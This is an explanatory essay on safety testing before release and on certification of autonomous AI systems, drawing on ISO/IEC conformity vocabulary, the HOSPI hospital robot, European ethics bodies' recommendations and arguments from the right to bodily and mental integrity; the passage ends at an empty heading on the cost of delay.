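# Safety testing before release and certification of autonomous AI systems

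## What counts as testing before release, and what counts as certification?

Safety testing before release means running a product under chosen conditions, before the public can buy or encounter it, to find out whether it is likely to hurt anyone. Certification means that an independent body states in writing that the product meets stated requirements. Makers of lifts, aircraft and electrical appliances have long had to deal with both, but how they apply to autonomous systems is a newer question. Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out tasks in their environment without direct human control of each action. They include driverless cars, delivery robots, some medical software, drones, chatbots and AI agents that operate a computer.

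No person steers an autonomous AI system from moment to moment, so often nobody can correct an error as it happens. Ethics bodies and regulators have therefore asked developers to look for errors before release. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, did so in a 2018 statement. Testing, certification and approval are different things, and a developer can have any one without the others, but people discussing these demands often treat them as the same.

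A hospital delivery robot illustrates the differences. Panasonic's brochure for its HOSPI robot describes a wheeled cabinet 1.39 metres tall that carries medicines and specimens around a hospital. It shares corridors with nurses, patients and visitors, so a fault could injure someone who never chose to deal with a robot.

### Autonomy and release

Some hospital robots are barely autonomous. *Robots & Robotics in Hospitals* (Timmins, 2023), a talk for California's hospital building authority, distinguishes automatic guided vehicles from autonomous mobile robots. An automatic guided vehicle follows magnetic tape or beacons and cannot change its own route. An autonomous mobile robot navigates by laser and makes some decisions without human intervention. HOSPI is an autonomous mobile robot by this definition because it uses a stored map and steers around people with sensors.

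The EU's AI Act treats autonomy as a matter of degree. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online edition of the Act's definitions, describes an AI system as one designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy". Such a system infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings, so the definition covers chatbots as well as robots.

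Release is when a developer first sells a system, puts it into service or makes it available to people outside its development. The AI Act distinguishes two kinds of release. "Placing on the market" is the first supply in the EU in the course of business, paid or free. "Putting into service" is supply for first use, including the developer's own use, so a hospital that built a robot for its own wards would release it without selling it.

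Release tends to come in stages. A developer may start with internal use, then run trials with selected customers, then a limited service, and only later offer the system for general sale. Panasonic's delivery robot HOSPI took roughly this path. Panasonic (2013) reported that it had been testing the robot at the Matsushita Memorial Hospital in Osaka since 2010, and that the results had persuaded the company to start selling it in October 2013. *Panasonic Autonomous Delivery Robots* (ManufacturingTomorrow, 2015) reports that Changi General Hospital in Singapore began its own experimental use in February 2015 and brought in four robots in phases.

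Trials on a working hospital ward are awkward for any rule that applies "before release", because the robot poses the same risk to people there whether or not anyone has bought it. The AI Act has a special category for such trials, testing in real-world conditions, which does not count as release if the developer meets certain conditions. These tests are still regulated, because Article 2(8), as reproduced by ETO AGORA, exempts research and testing before release from the Act but does not extend that exemption to real-world tests.

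### Tests, inspections, audits and statements

Most of the vocabulary for checking products comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), also known as ISO/IEC 17000, which two international standards organisations publish jointly. Its broadest term, conformity assessment, means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements, though an assessment can also find that it does not. The thing assessed can be a product, design, process, person or organisation. The requirement can be detailed, such as "stops within half a metre of an obstacle", or general, such as "does not endanger patients", which is much harder to check.

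Several activities supply the evidence:

- A test determines one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure. An engineer might drive the robot at a dummy fifty times and measure where it stops.
- An inspection examines the object and decides whether it conforms, sometimes on professional judgement. An inspector might look over the charging station and the link between the robot and the lift.
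- An audit gathers records and other information and judges how far they show that requirements are met. An auditor might read the maker's fault logs and ask who approves changes to the software.

"Evaluation" is a looser word. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, uses it to mean weighing the evidence before issuing a certificate. AI developers mostly use it for what ISO/IEC would call a test, such as measuring how often a model gives dangerous advice in response to a fixed set of questions.

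None of these activities produces a certificate by itself. As Carnahan and Phelps stress, a test or an inspection only produces information. Certification also requires someone to review the evidence, decide whether it demonstrates conformity and issue a statement saying so, which ISO/IEC calls an attestation. The statement provides assurance but is not itself a legal guarantee.

Every attestation also has a scope. Readers easily overlook it, and a buyer who sees only the word "certified" cannot tell whether it is narrow or broad. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers only a coffee pot's cord gives no grounds for confidence in the pot, because the heating element could still be dangerous. Similarly, a robot certified only for electrical safety might still run into people. UL Solutions (2026) issued its first certificate for a robot in public spaces to a machine that scans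 shop shelves, after testing it for safe autonomous movement as well as for fire and electric shock.

### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classifies assessments by the assessor's interest in the product. A first-party assessment comes from the organisation that provides the product, or from an outside consultant acting for that organisation and under its control. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a hospital that tries a robot before buying it. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

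Regulators who protect consumers count as second parties because they represent users' interests. ISO/IEC calls a first-party attestation a declaration and a third-party attestation a certification, but it has no word for a second-party one, so public law uses its own terms, such as authorisation and approval. Everyday usage is looser, and even Carnahan and Phelps write of government "certification programs" for meat and amusement rides.

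"Self-certification" is the established term for a developer's own declaration that its product meets the requirements, with no outside check beforehand, although the term is a contradiction in the vocabulary used here. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) worked through the process with a program that recognises emotions from faces. They rebuilt the program, assessed it against a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, fixed the faults they found and assessed it again. It then met the criteria for reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions. They did not conclude that it complied with the AI Act, because a catalogue cannot replace the official standards, which were still incomplete.

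Carnahan and Phelps consider a declaration a suitable substitute for a certificate where a faulty product would do little harm, or where the authorities can punish the seller or get the product off the market. EU product law makes a similar distinction. According to the European Union's *Conformity assessment*, a guidance page for businesses, manufacturers may assess some products themselves, but for others they must involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, points out that even then the manufacturer is ultimately responsible for the product.

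Technical standards do not shift that responsibility either. According to the European Commission's guide to product rules, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), manufacturers can choose whether to follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has requested in support of a law. Once the Official Journal has published the standard's reference, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. The manufacturer must still assess all the product's risks, including any that the standard leaves out. For example, a robot maker that fully follows a standard on collisions could still have to assess what happens when a drug cabinet fails to lock.

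Laboratories and certification bodies also need to be checked. Accreditation is a formal third-party statement that such a body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. According to the Council of the European Union, a national accreditation body in the EU can restrict, suspend or withdraw accreditation. The chain of independent checks ends with the accreditation bodies, which declare their own conformity and may be reviewed by their counterparts elsewhere.

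### Permission, safety cases and monitoring

Authorisation is a public authority's permission to release or operate a system. It may be based on a certificate, on test results or on neither. Type approval is a form of authorisation common in vehicle law. The authority approves a design, and the manufacturer may then sell vehicles built to that design without getting separate approval for each one.

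A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Unlike a test report, it must include an explanation of why the evidence is enough. For the delivery robot, the top claim might be that it will not seriously injure anyone on the wards. Narrower claims would support this one, such as that the robot detects a person lying on the floor or that its brakes engage when the power fails, each with test results attached. If the argument is based on level corridors and walking speed, it no longer holds when the hospital sends the robot down a ramp.

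Some checks begin only after release. Post-market monitoring means collecting and reviewing experience from a system in use so that the developer can correct faults or withdraw the product. Surveillance, as ISO/IEC uses the term, is narrower. It means repeating the assessment so that a certificate stays valid, and the body that issued the certificate can suspend or withdraw it. Both are more pressing for software because an update can suddenly change how a robot behaves. The AI Act calls a serious change a "substantial modification", which includes a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects whether the system still complies.

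### Five documents about one robot

A hospital that is thinking of buying a delivery robot might find five documents in the file.

| Document | Who issues it | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test report | The maker | How the robot behaved in the maker's own trials | Whether an outsider would get the same results |
| Accredited laboratory's result | An independent laboratory | Measured characteristics of the robot it received | Whether those figures make the robot safe enough |
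| Certificate for the robot | A certification body | That the robot meets a named standard | Hazards outside the standard, and the particular building |
| Certificate for the management system | A certification body | That the company runs itself by set procedures | How any given robot behaves |
| Regulator's permission | A public authority | That the hospital may install or use the robot | Whatever the authority did not examine |

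Panasonic put HOSPI on sale in October 2013 on the strength of its hospital trials, two and a half years before the robot received a certificate. Panasonic (2016) announced that a Japanese testing organisation had certified HOSPI on 20 April 2016 under the country's new safety standards for personal care robots. Those standards came out the same day, so no one could have certified the robot to them in 2013. Panasonic had also helped to formulate safety standards for such robots. Manufacturers commonly do this, as they often know the hazards best, but it means that a standard applied by an independent body may not have been written independently.

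Certifying how an organisation is managed is different from certifying that its product is safe. Panasonic's brochure for the HOSPI robot lists the robot's safety certification with a footnote, "certification in progress", and elsewhere mentions that the group's factories hold ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. The factories' certificate had no bearing on whether HOSPI would hit a patient. The two kinds of certification could also be confused in AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and Autischer and colleagues point out that it is not a technical specification for individual systems. A company could therefore hold the certificate and still release a dangerous model.

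A maker can also have a system tested without having it certified. For example, it may pay an accredited laboratory to measure stopping distances without asking anyone to decide whether they are short enough.

California requires approval for hospital delivery robots but does not require the robots to be certified. *Automated Guided Vehicle Systems (AGVS)* (2020), a policy from the state's hospital building authority, OSHPD, requires approval for both installing and using the robots. The hospital, rather than the manufacturer, applies and submits a plan of how the robots will operate. Much of the plan concerns fire. Robots may not park in exit corridors, and they should not be able to open a fire door where a smoke detector has gone off. A fire door may normally delay closing by no more than ten seconds to let a robot pass. The local fire authority must also agree. The policy offers an American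 standard for driverless industrial vehicles as a guide, and it leaves the safety of patients, staff and visitors to the hospital.

HOSPI's Japanese certificate would not have been enough to allow the robot into a Californian hospital ward, because the certifier had examined the robot itself, while the state needed information about the building with the robot operating in it.

A rule that an autonomous system "must be tested before release" settles little unless it also specifies what the developer must test and who decides whether the result is good enough. In Osaka, Panasonic chose the trials and judged for itself that the robot was ready for sale. In California, the state chose what to test, mainly fire safety, and reserved the decision for itself and the local fire authority.

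## What have ethics bodies asked developers to test?

The broadest early demand for testing before release is in the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*, which the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies adopted on 9 March 2018. The group proposed nine principles for AI and robotics, based on the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under principle (g), developers must take three forms of safety into account, and the group wanted all three "strictly tested before release".

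Several other bodies made demands between 2017 and 2021. Some of these demands were narrower, covering only cars or only robots, for example, but were clearer about who should judge the results. Not all of the bodies were ethics committees in the usual sense. The European Parliament is a legislature, but it cannot formally propose EU laws, so it made its demands as requests to the European Commission.

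### Three forms of safety

External safety means the safety of a system's users and surroundings. A driverless car that fails to notice a cyclist is unsafe in this sense, and so is a hospital robot that knocks a patient over.

Internal robustness means that the system works reliably and withstands interference. The group's example was hacking. A failure of robustness can quickly become a failure of external safety, since someone who takes over a car's software could drive it into a crowd. Engineers can test whether a car avoids obstacles by putting obstacles in its way, but they have to try to hack it to find out whether it resists hackers.

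The group tied emotional safety, a less familiar idea, to human-machine interaction but did not explain it further. A reasonable reading is freedom from psychological harm caused by dealing with a machine, for example if a chatbot makes a distressed user feel worse. A year earlier, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) had raised a similar concern. It called for special attention to the emotional bonds that people, particularly children, the elderly and people with disabilities, might form with robots.

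The group had in mind systems as varied as self-driving cars, robotic weapons, chatbots, trading software and medical diagnosis. It wanted every form of safety tested, so chatbot developers would have to run safety tests even though their products have no moving parts, and carmakers would have to test more than braking distances.

The tests are meant to protect people's right to bodily and mental integrity and to a safe environment. The group added that vulnerable people deserve special attention, which affects test design, since a robot that healthy adults can easily step around might still trip someone with a walking frame. The group also asked for attention to military and other harmful uses of civilian AI, which requires a different kind of test to measure what a malicious person could do with a system that works perfectly.

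The group also described the actions of machine-learning systems as often no longer intelligible to humans, and warned that many systems may do things their designers did not foresee. This strengthens the case for testing, because nobody can establish that such a system is safe just by reading its code. The group did not discuss that it also makes the tests less conclusive, since developers mostly test situations that somebody has thought of.

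### What the group left unsettled

Principle (g) makes developers responsible for taking safety into account but does not specify who should do the testing. Developers are the natural candidates, although the wording also allows for an outside laboratory or a public authority.

The group also did not set a pass mark. It used the word "strictly" to describe how to test, but did not say what result is good enough. Under another principle, it wrote that applications should not pose "unacceptable risks of harm", which presumably means that some risks are acceptable. Principle (g), however, is meant to ensure that systems do not infringe on people's integrity at all. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot bruises one person in every hundred thousand trips. The hospital could cite the statement to call that an acceptable risk, or to call every bruise an infringement.

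The group did not provide for anyone to check the results either. A developer that ran its own tests and was satisfied with them could therefore claim to have met principle (g).

Certification appears in the statement only as an open question. Among the governance questions that autonomous systems raise, the group listed "testing and certification" as separate items, next to inspection and monitoring. It then required testing but not certification.

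The group was writing principles rather than regulations, so the gaps matter mainly when people quote principle (g) as though it were a complete rule. It called the principles a first step towards guidelines that might later support standards and laws, and it asked the European Commission to investigate which existing laws could deal with the problems.

### Trials among the public

In its 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament called testing robots in real-life scenarios essential for identifying and assessing their risks. It asked the European Commission to draw up uniform criteria for member states to use in choosing test areas.

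Trials in a real environment expose people to a robot before anyone has shown that it is safe. Parliament addressed this in an annex containing a model licence for designers, under which they should obtain a positive opinion from a research ethics committee before such trials. They should also work with potential users to evaluate the robot's risks, including cognitive and psychological ones. Under the accompanying voluntary code of conduct, research should normally expose people to no more risk than they meet in ordinary life.

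One clause of the code calls for informed consent before any interaction between a person and a machine. A hospital could ask its patients, but a company testing a driverless car in a city cannot ask every pedestrian. Taken literally, the clause would rule out the road trials that Parliament considered essential. It appears under the heading of privacy, so Parliament may have been thinking only of data collection.

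Parliament's definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", so a chatbot would not qualify. The resolution is also vague about what counts as passing. It says robots should move from research to the market after "appropriate safety evaluations", in line with the precautionary principle.

Parliament seems to have taken certification for granted and wanted less duplication. It recalled that testing, certification and market approval should be needed in only one member state, and it wanted effective market surveillance alongside this.

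### Safer than a human driver

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) proposed a pass mark. The transport minister had appointed its fourteen members, who included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research, philosophers, lawyers and an auxiliary bishop. Under their second rule, licensing an automated driving system is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, which they called a positive balance of risks. Later in the report they wrote, more strictly, that developers may not deploy automated driving functions unless these are "statistically safer than human drivers".

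Simulations and engineering arguments could support a promise of less harm. Statistical evidence is harder to get before release, because a car's road record comes mainly from driving on roads. The commission recognized this difficulty and asked how much safer a system must be for society to accept it, and which methods would give reliable confidence in its safety. It left both questions open.

It did not specify which human drivers to compare against either. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could beat the average and still drive worse than a careful person.

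Risk can also shift from one group to another even when the overall balance is positive. The commission thought that programming cars to minimise the number of victims in unavoidable crashes could be justified if this reduced the risk to every road user equally. It did not apply that condition to licensing. Under that condition, a car that halved passenger deaths but slightly increased cyclist deaths would fail, even if it saved lives overall.

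If automated cars would already prevent deaths, delaying them for further tests also leads to deaths, and the commission accepted part of this argument against overly strict requirements. Under its sixth rule, introducing such systems may even be ethically required where they can reduce harm. Its third rule allows their introduction despite unavoidable residual risks if the overall balance is positive. The European Group's statement contains nothing similar, since principle (g) mentions only the harm that a released system might do.

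The commission used a different measure for hacking. It considered automated driving justifiable only if conceivable attacks would not do enough harm to permanently shatter people's confidence in road transport. This is a strange threshold for an engineer to work with, because public confidence depends on news coverage as well as the number of injuries.

The commission was also wary of cars that go on learning after they leave the factory, because they gradually become different from the cars that were tested. It wanted self-learning software kept away from safety-critical functions until there was enough certainty that it could judge situations correctly and meet safety requirements. It suggested that a neutral body collect dangerous traffic situations in a catalogue, from which experts could develop common standards and possibly acceptance tests. It also suggested that cars in everyday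 use check for critical updates and make an automated function unavailable if one is missing.

The commission said that the state is responsible for the safety of these systems on public roads, so they need official licensing and monitoring. Such a licence is an authorisation. The commission mentioned certificates mostly for components, such as data from an outside map provider, whose quality the carmaker would otherwise have to take on trust.

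### Guidelines for AI in general

The EU's next guidelines, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), covered all AI. A High-Level Expert Group set up by the European Commission presented them after a public consultation on a draft drew more than 500 comments. The experts thought trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Inside Privacy's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists testing and validation among the technical measures they recommended, and certification among the non-technical ones, along with regulation, codes of conduct and education.

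The guidelines came with an assessment list that organisations could apply to their own systems. According to SCL's *European Commission launches pilot stage of trustworthy AI assessment guidelines* (2019), the European Commission invited organisations to try the list in practice and send comments until 1 December 2019. This was sensible because a list that works for a chatbot may be useless for a surgical robot. But organisations that use the list are assessing themselves, and nobody else has to agree with their answers.

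A separate group of experts advised the European Commission on driverless mobility. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), made twenty recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. According to AIhub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2020), the experts worked out what each recommendation meant for different groups, including manufacturers and policymakers. The European Group had not divided up the work this way.

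The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, extended the demand beyond Europe in November 2021 when they adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Under the Recommendation, the organisations behind a system that may threaten human rights should test it broadly before putting it on the market, if necessary in real-world conditions, as part of a wider ethical impact assessment. UNESCO also encouraged states to consider certification schemes, with stricter ones for more sensitive uses. The Recommendation is not binding and sets no numerical pass mark.

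### Parliament's certificate of ethical compliance

The European Parliament made the most detailed demand for certification. On 20 October 2020 it voted 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions, to call for a new EU regulation on AI and robotics (*Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, 2020). Its legal affairs committee had already drafted the regulation in the Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020).

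Under the committee's draft, an independent public authority in each member state would first decide whether a system was high-risk, considering its sector, its intended use and how severe the harm could be. It would then assess whether a high-risk system complied with the regulation, issue a "European certificate of ethical compliance" if it did, and monitor it afterwards. Developers of other systems could apply for a certificate voluntarily.

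Unlike the European Group, the committee decided who would check systems. It did not specify which tests the authority would run, leaving the method to binding guidelines that the European Commission or another EU body would write. The draft sets only general standards, such as that a system must have an "adequate level of security" and perform as reliably as its user can reasonably expect.

The certificate would also have covered much more than safety. The authority would have had to examine human oversight, bias, privacy, environmental impact, disinformation and whether the system widened the gender gap. The draft's definition of harm is also broad, and includes mental injury, financial loss and the loss of a job. This breadth would have helped by denying the certificate to systems that were physically safe but harmful in other ways. But the authority would have had to reduce very different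 findings to one yes or no, and inspectors who can judge a robot's brakes may know little about its effect on equality.

It is unclear whether a developer would have needed the certificate before release. The draft articles on assessment and certification do not expressly forbid selling a high-risk system without one. The committee separately suggested that a certificate could be a condition for selling high-risk systems to public bodies, which would be redundant if every sale required one.

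| Body and year | What to test or assess | Who does it | Threshold | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2017 | Robots, including in real-life conditions | Designers, once an ethics committee agrees to real-world tests | "Appropriate" safety evaluation | Assumed, but in one member state only |
| Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017 | Automated driving systems | Testers not named; the state licenses | Safer than human drivers, by an unstated margin | State licence; certificates suggested for outside data |
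| European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, 2018 | External safety, robustness and emotional safety | Not stated; probably developers | None | Raised as a question only |
| High-Level Expert Group, 2019 | AI systems in general | Organisations, using an assessment list | No figure | Recommended as a non-technical measure |
| European Parliament, 2020 | High-risk systems, for safety and wider ethical requirements | National authorities | Compliance with the draft regulation | Yes |
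| UNESCO, 2021 | Systems that may threaten human rights | The organisations behind them | No figure | States should consider it |

### Which demands became law

The German parliament passed an Act on autonomous driving in July 2021 that took up several of the Ethics Commission's ideas. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) compared the Act with the commission's report in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*. Lütge had been a member of the commission, so the comparison is partly an insider's view.

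The Act allows vehicles to drive themselves in designated areas. If something goes wrong, the vehicle must be able to stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights, much as the commission had wanted. In an unavoidable accident, its software must give human life priority over other interests and may not weigh people by personal characteristics. This also follows the commission, but in less detail. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the Act does not define "personal characteristics", so a developer cannot tell whether the software may treat a jaywalker differently from someone obeying the law.

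The commission's requirement that a system be statistically safer than human drivers is harder to recognise in the Act. As Kriebitz and colleagues summarise it, the Act's general rule is that the system should aim to reduce road deaths. This is a weaker requirement, and it was probably also easier to legislate because nobody had to agree on how to measure it.

Parliament's certificate of ethical compliance did not become law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 cites the 2020 resolution in a footnote but lets the developers of many high-risk systems assess their own products. Later law came closer to meeting the European Group's more basic demand. The AI Act obliges developers to test high-risk systems before release, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI provides for testing before first use "where appropriate".

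## Why might people have a right that systems be tested first?

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies linked testing to the right to bodily and mental integrity in a single sentence and did not argue for the link. An argument for it could run as follows:

1. People have a right to bodily and mental integrity, so others may not interfere with their bodies or minds without justification.
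2. Releasing an untested autonomous system exposes people to such interference.
3. Testing before release is a reasonable way to prevent it.
4. Developers therefore owe people testing, and states must require it.

European law supports much of this, though it protects the body more clearly than the mind. It is less clear that merely exposing someone to a risk violates a right, or that testing is worthwhile when the delay may lead to deaths.

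### Integrity in European law

Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to respect for their physical and mental integrity. The rest of the article concerns medicine and biology, requiring informed consent and prohibiting eugenics, reproductive cloning and making money from body parts. Neither the article nor its official explanations mention machines or testing, so anyone who derives a testing duty from Article 3 has to rely on its general first sentence.

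The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate and older treaty, does not mention integrity, but the European Court of Human Rights has read the right to integrity into Article 8, which protects private and family life. The threshold for infringing bodily integrity is low. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025) gives the example of swabbing the inside of someone's cheek without valid consent, which infringes the right even though it takes moments and usually causes no pain. The swab is deliberate, though, unlike a robot accidentally knocking a patient over.

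The Court's cases on dangerous activities are closer to accidents of this kind. In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, causing a landslide that buried slum housing below. Thirty-nine people died, including nine members of one man's family. In the case he brought, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Court held that the right to life in Article 2 obliges states to protect people whenever an activity, public or private, may endanger life.

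According to a case-law guide from the European Court of Human Rights (2025), states need rules on licensing, operating and supervising dangerous activities, and the rules must make those responsible take practical precautions. States must also have procedures for finding shortcomings, and the public has a right to information about the risks.

This comes close to a duty to require testing. However, the guide's examples include asbestos, nuclear tests, a reservoir and rocket fuel production, none of which is an autonomous system. A driverless car could plausibly be added to the list, but a chatbot would be harder to include because it rarely threatens anyone's life.

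A state is also responsible only if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, about the danger. In a judgment about an accident at a holiday club, reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria, the Court did not blame the authorities for failing to regulate the club more strictly, because it did not consider the club's sports a real and immediate risk to life. If a system is untested, the authorities may not know of any particular fault, so a victim would have to argue that they ought to have required someone to look for one.

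### What mental integrity covers

An interference with the mind must have "sufficiently adverse" effects to infringe Article 8, and the Court has not explained in detail what that means. According to Ligthart, the Court has applied the protection to bullying at school, well-founded fear of physical abuse and defamation in the media. The law therefore already covers some harm done through words, which is how a chatbot would cause harm.

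Scholars have proposed more precise definitions, usually with drugs, brain stimulation and implants in mind. Bublitz and Merkel argued in 2014 for a right to "mental self-determination". They found it strange that cutting someone's hair can be a criminal offence while deliberately causing mental suffering often is not. This right would protect people from severe interference that undermines their control over their own minds or exploits existing weaknesses. A chatbot that exploited a user's loneliness to keep them talking might infringe it.

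In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) set three conditions for a threat to mental integrity. Someone must directly access and manipulate neural signals, do so without informed consent, and cause physical or psychological harm. Hackers who overrode the signals between a user's brain and a brain-controlled wheelchair could meet these conditions. An ordinary chatbot could not meet the first, however much it distressed people, because its words reach the brain through the eyes and ears.

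Ligthart objects that the condition of direct access would shrink the protection people already have, since threats and defamation also work through the senses. The harm condition would exclude secretly making someone happier with a small electric current to the brain, which many people would consider an obvious violation. It could also cover too much, since being told by a loved one that you are a disappointment can be devastating, but nobody has a right never to hear it.

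Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, understand this right as one against certain kinds of interference with the mind without consent, whether or not the interference causes harm. They imagine a barista who slips a mild antidepressant into a gloomy customer's coffee, lifting his mood for a few hours. This seems to them more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way, than slipping him an asthma drug that intrudes on his body to a similar degree. They explain the difference by a duty not to interfere with other people's minds.

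Interference must be significant to infringe the right, and the means also matter. A good argument may change someone's mind completely without infringing it. Douglas and Forsberg suggest that random rewards in computer games and endless newsfeeds might infringe the right if it is understood broadly. They do not claim to have shown that the law should recognise the right.

These definitions would lead to different tests. If only harm counts, a chatbot's developer could check whether users become more anxious or depressed. If any significant influence without consent counts, the developer would also have to check whether the chatbot changes users' opinions or habits without their noticing. Ligthart's preferred definition is of this broader kind. It fits the case law better, but it is hard to turn into a pass mark because nobody has settled how significant an influence must be.

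### Is a risk already an interference?

An untested delivery robot will not harm most people who walk past it, and it is not obvious that its maker has wronged them.

Douglas and Forsberg describe an intruder who injects a sleeping person with a little sterile salt water. The victim notices no effect, yet the intruder has clearly wronged them, so an interference can be wrong without being harmful. This case differs from that of a robot that rolls past someone safely, because the intruder pierces the victim's skin and the robot touches nobody.

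*Dominating Risk Impositions* summarises a stronger view, held by the philosopher John Oberdiek, that people who impose a risk on others claim an authority they do not have over those others' lives. On this view, the maker wrongs passers-by as soon as it sends the untested robot down the corridor.

Almost everyone imposes risks on others, as drivers do on pedestrians every day, and life would come to a halt if this were always wrong. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which is outweighed only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Ordinary traffic might qualify, because pedestrians also depend on ambulances and deliveries.

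I find Hansson's version the most useful for testing, because it makes clear what the tests are for. A patient may well benefit from a robot that brings medicines sooner, but nobody can tell whether the patient gains or loses overall until somebody has measured how often the robot hits people.

Tests cannot fully answer this either, because they mostly produce averages, and a frail patient may face a much higher risk than the average patient. *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* argues that theories that need a number for each person's risk give well-meaning people little practical guidance.

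In law, exposure to a serious risk can be enough to violate a person's rights. When the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2025 on the illegal dumping of toxic waste in the Italian region of Campania, it did not require residents to prove that the pollution had caused a particular illness. In an earlier case from Malta, the Court considered people who had been exposed to asbestos but had no life-threatening condition under Article 8 (respect for private and family life) instead of Article 2 (the right to life). The Court has not extended this protection to every small risk, and a slight chance of being bruised by a hospital robot would probably not qualify.

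### Who owes the testing?

Human rights law mainly binds states. According to the European Commission's *Know your rights*, national authorities must comply with the Charter only when implementing EU law. A pedestrian hit by an untested car would therefore normally rely on national law against the carmaker, not on Article 3. National law often protects the body against private people. Douglas and Forsberg point out that in English law, touching someone without consent can be both a crime and a civil wrong.

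The duty to regulate dangerous activities closes much of this gap, because states must also control private companies. For example, the Court has treated asbestos exposure at a private metalworks as a dangerous activity. The state therefore legally owes people adequate rules, and companies owe testing if those rules require it. The claim that developers owe people testing directly is stronger as a moral claim than as a legal one, since a developer who skips tests in a country with no testing law may still be acting wrongly.

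The right also does not clearly require testing. An untested robot that happens to be safe leaves a person as physically unharmed as a tested one does. The Court lets states choose how to meet their obligations and does not impose impossible or disproportionate burdens on them. A state could instead limit robots to walking speed, require a human supervisor or keep them out of crowded places.

Such limits might be enough for a light, slow machine, but someone has to find out whether a driverless car's safeguards work, and that seems to require testing. The right therefore supports a duty to have reasonable evidence of safety, with more evidence for systems that could do more damage. This does not imply that the evidence must include an independent certificate.

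Tests can themselves endanger people. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point to a death during road testing in 2018, well before human drivers' record would have led one to expect it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) raises the concern that too much road testing of immature technology may take place in vulnerable communities. The right to integrity is therefore a reason to require tests, but also to restrict road tests and use simulators and closed tracks first.

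### Other reasons to test first

The need to prevent harm can justify a duty to test without a theory of integrity. John Stuart Mill, quoted in *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, held that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Requiring developers to test dangerous machines fits this principle easily. Harm prevention also covers damage to property, which bodily and mental integrity do not. But if lawmakers just add up harms, they may drop expensive tests that protect only a few people.

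The European Group also asked for a precautionary approach. Precaution means guarding against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved that it will occur, so the developer has to produce the evidence. The argument for precaution is most persuasive when a fault could spread quickly, as when one software update reaches thousands of cars. But withholding a useful system may also cause serious harm that nobody has proved, so a regulator cannot decide when to stop testing on the basis of precaution alone.

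Consent is a more distinctive reason. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes introducing new technology as a social experiment, because some of its effects become known only when people use it. If so, bystanders resemble research subjects. Several European constitutions prohibit experiments on people without their consent. Poland's covers scientific experiments in general, and Bulgaria's requires written consent. EU rules on clinical trials require both informed consent and expected benefits that justify the foreseeable risks.

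Floridi, a philosopher who sat on the High-Level Expert Group that drew up the EU's 2019 guidelines, wrote in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* that AI "should never be beta-tested on humans or the environment". Taken literally, his rule would forbid road trials, as would the European Parliament's consent clause. A more workable version would bar developers from using the public to find faults they could have found in a laboratory.

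Pedestrians cannot individually consent to the risks of driverless cars, and medical research has a similar problem with children. *Does benefit justify research with children?* treats such research as one case of a wider problem, imposing risk without consent, which also arises in transport safety. Parents can decide for a child, and perhaps a parliament can decide for road users. A parliament's decision is a weak kind of consent, though, because pedestrians who voted against driverless cars still face the risk.

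Consent is easier to establish for chatbots. Ligthart argues that people who choose to read the news or listen to an argument at least implicitly consent to its influence, and the same could apply to someone who opens a chatbot. But users cannot consent to effects they don't know about, and they may not find out about them if the developer has never tested for them.

Developers also know far more about their systems than anyone else does. A hospital can try out a robot before buying it, but a visitor to the hospital cannot. If this gap in knowledge is the reason for testing, the developer should publish the results too, because even thorough tests do not help the visitor if they stay secret.

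Testing also makes it easier to hold someone accountable. The European Group insisted that moral responsibility cannot be shifted to technology, and test records help a court establish what the developer knew at release. Accountability alone is an incomplete reason for testing, since a company could keep excellent records and still release a dangerous robot.

### The cost of delay

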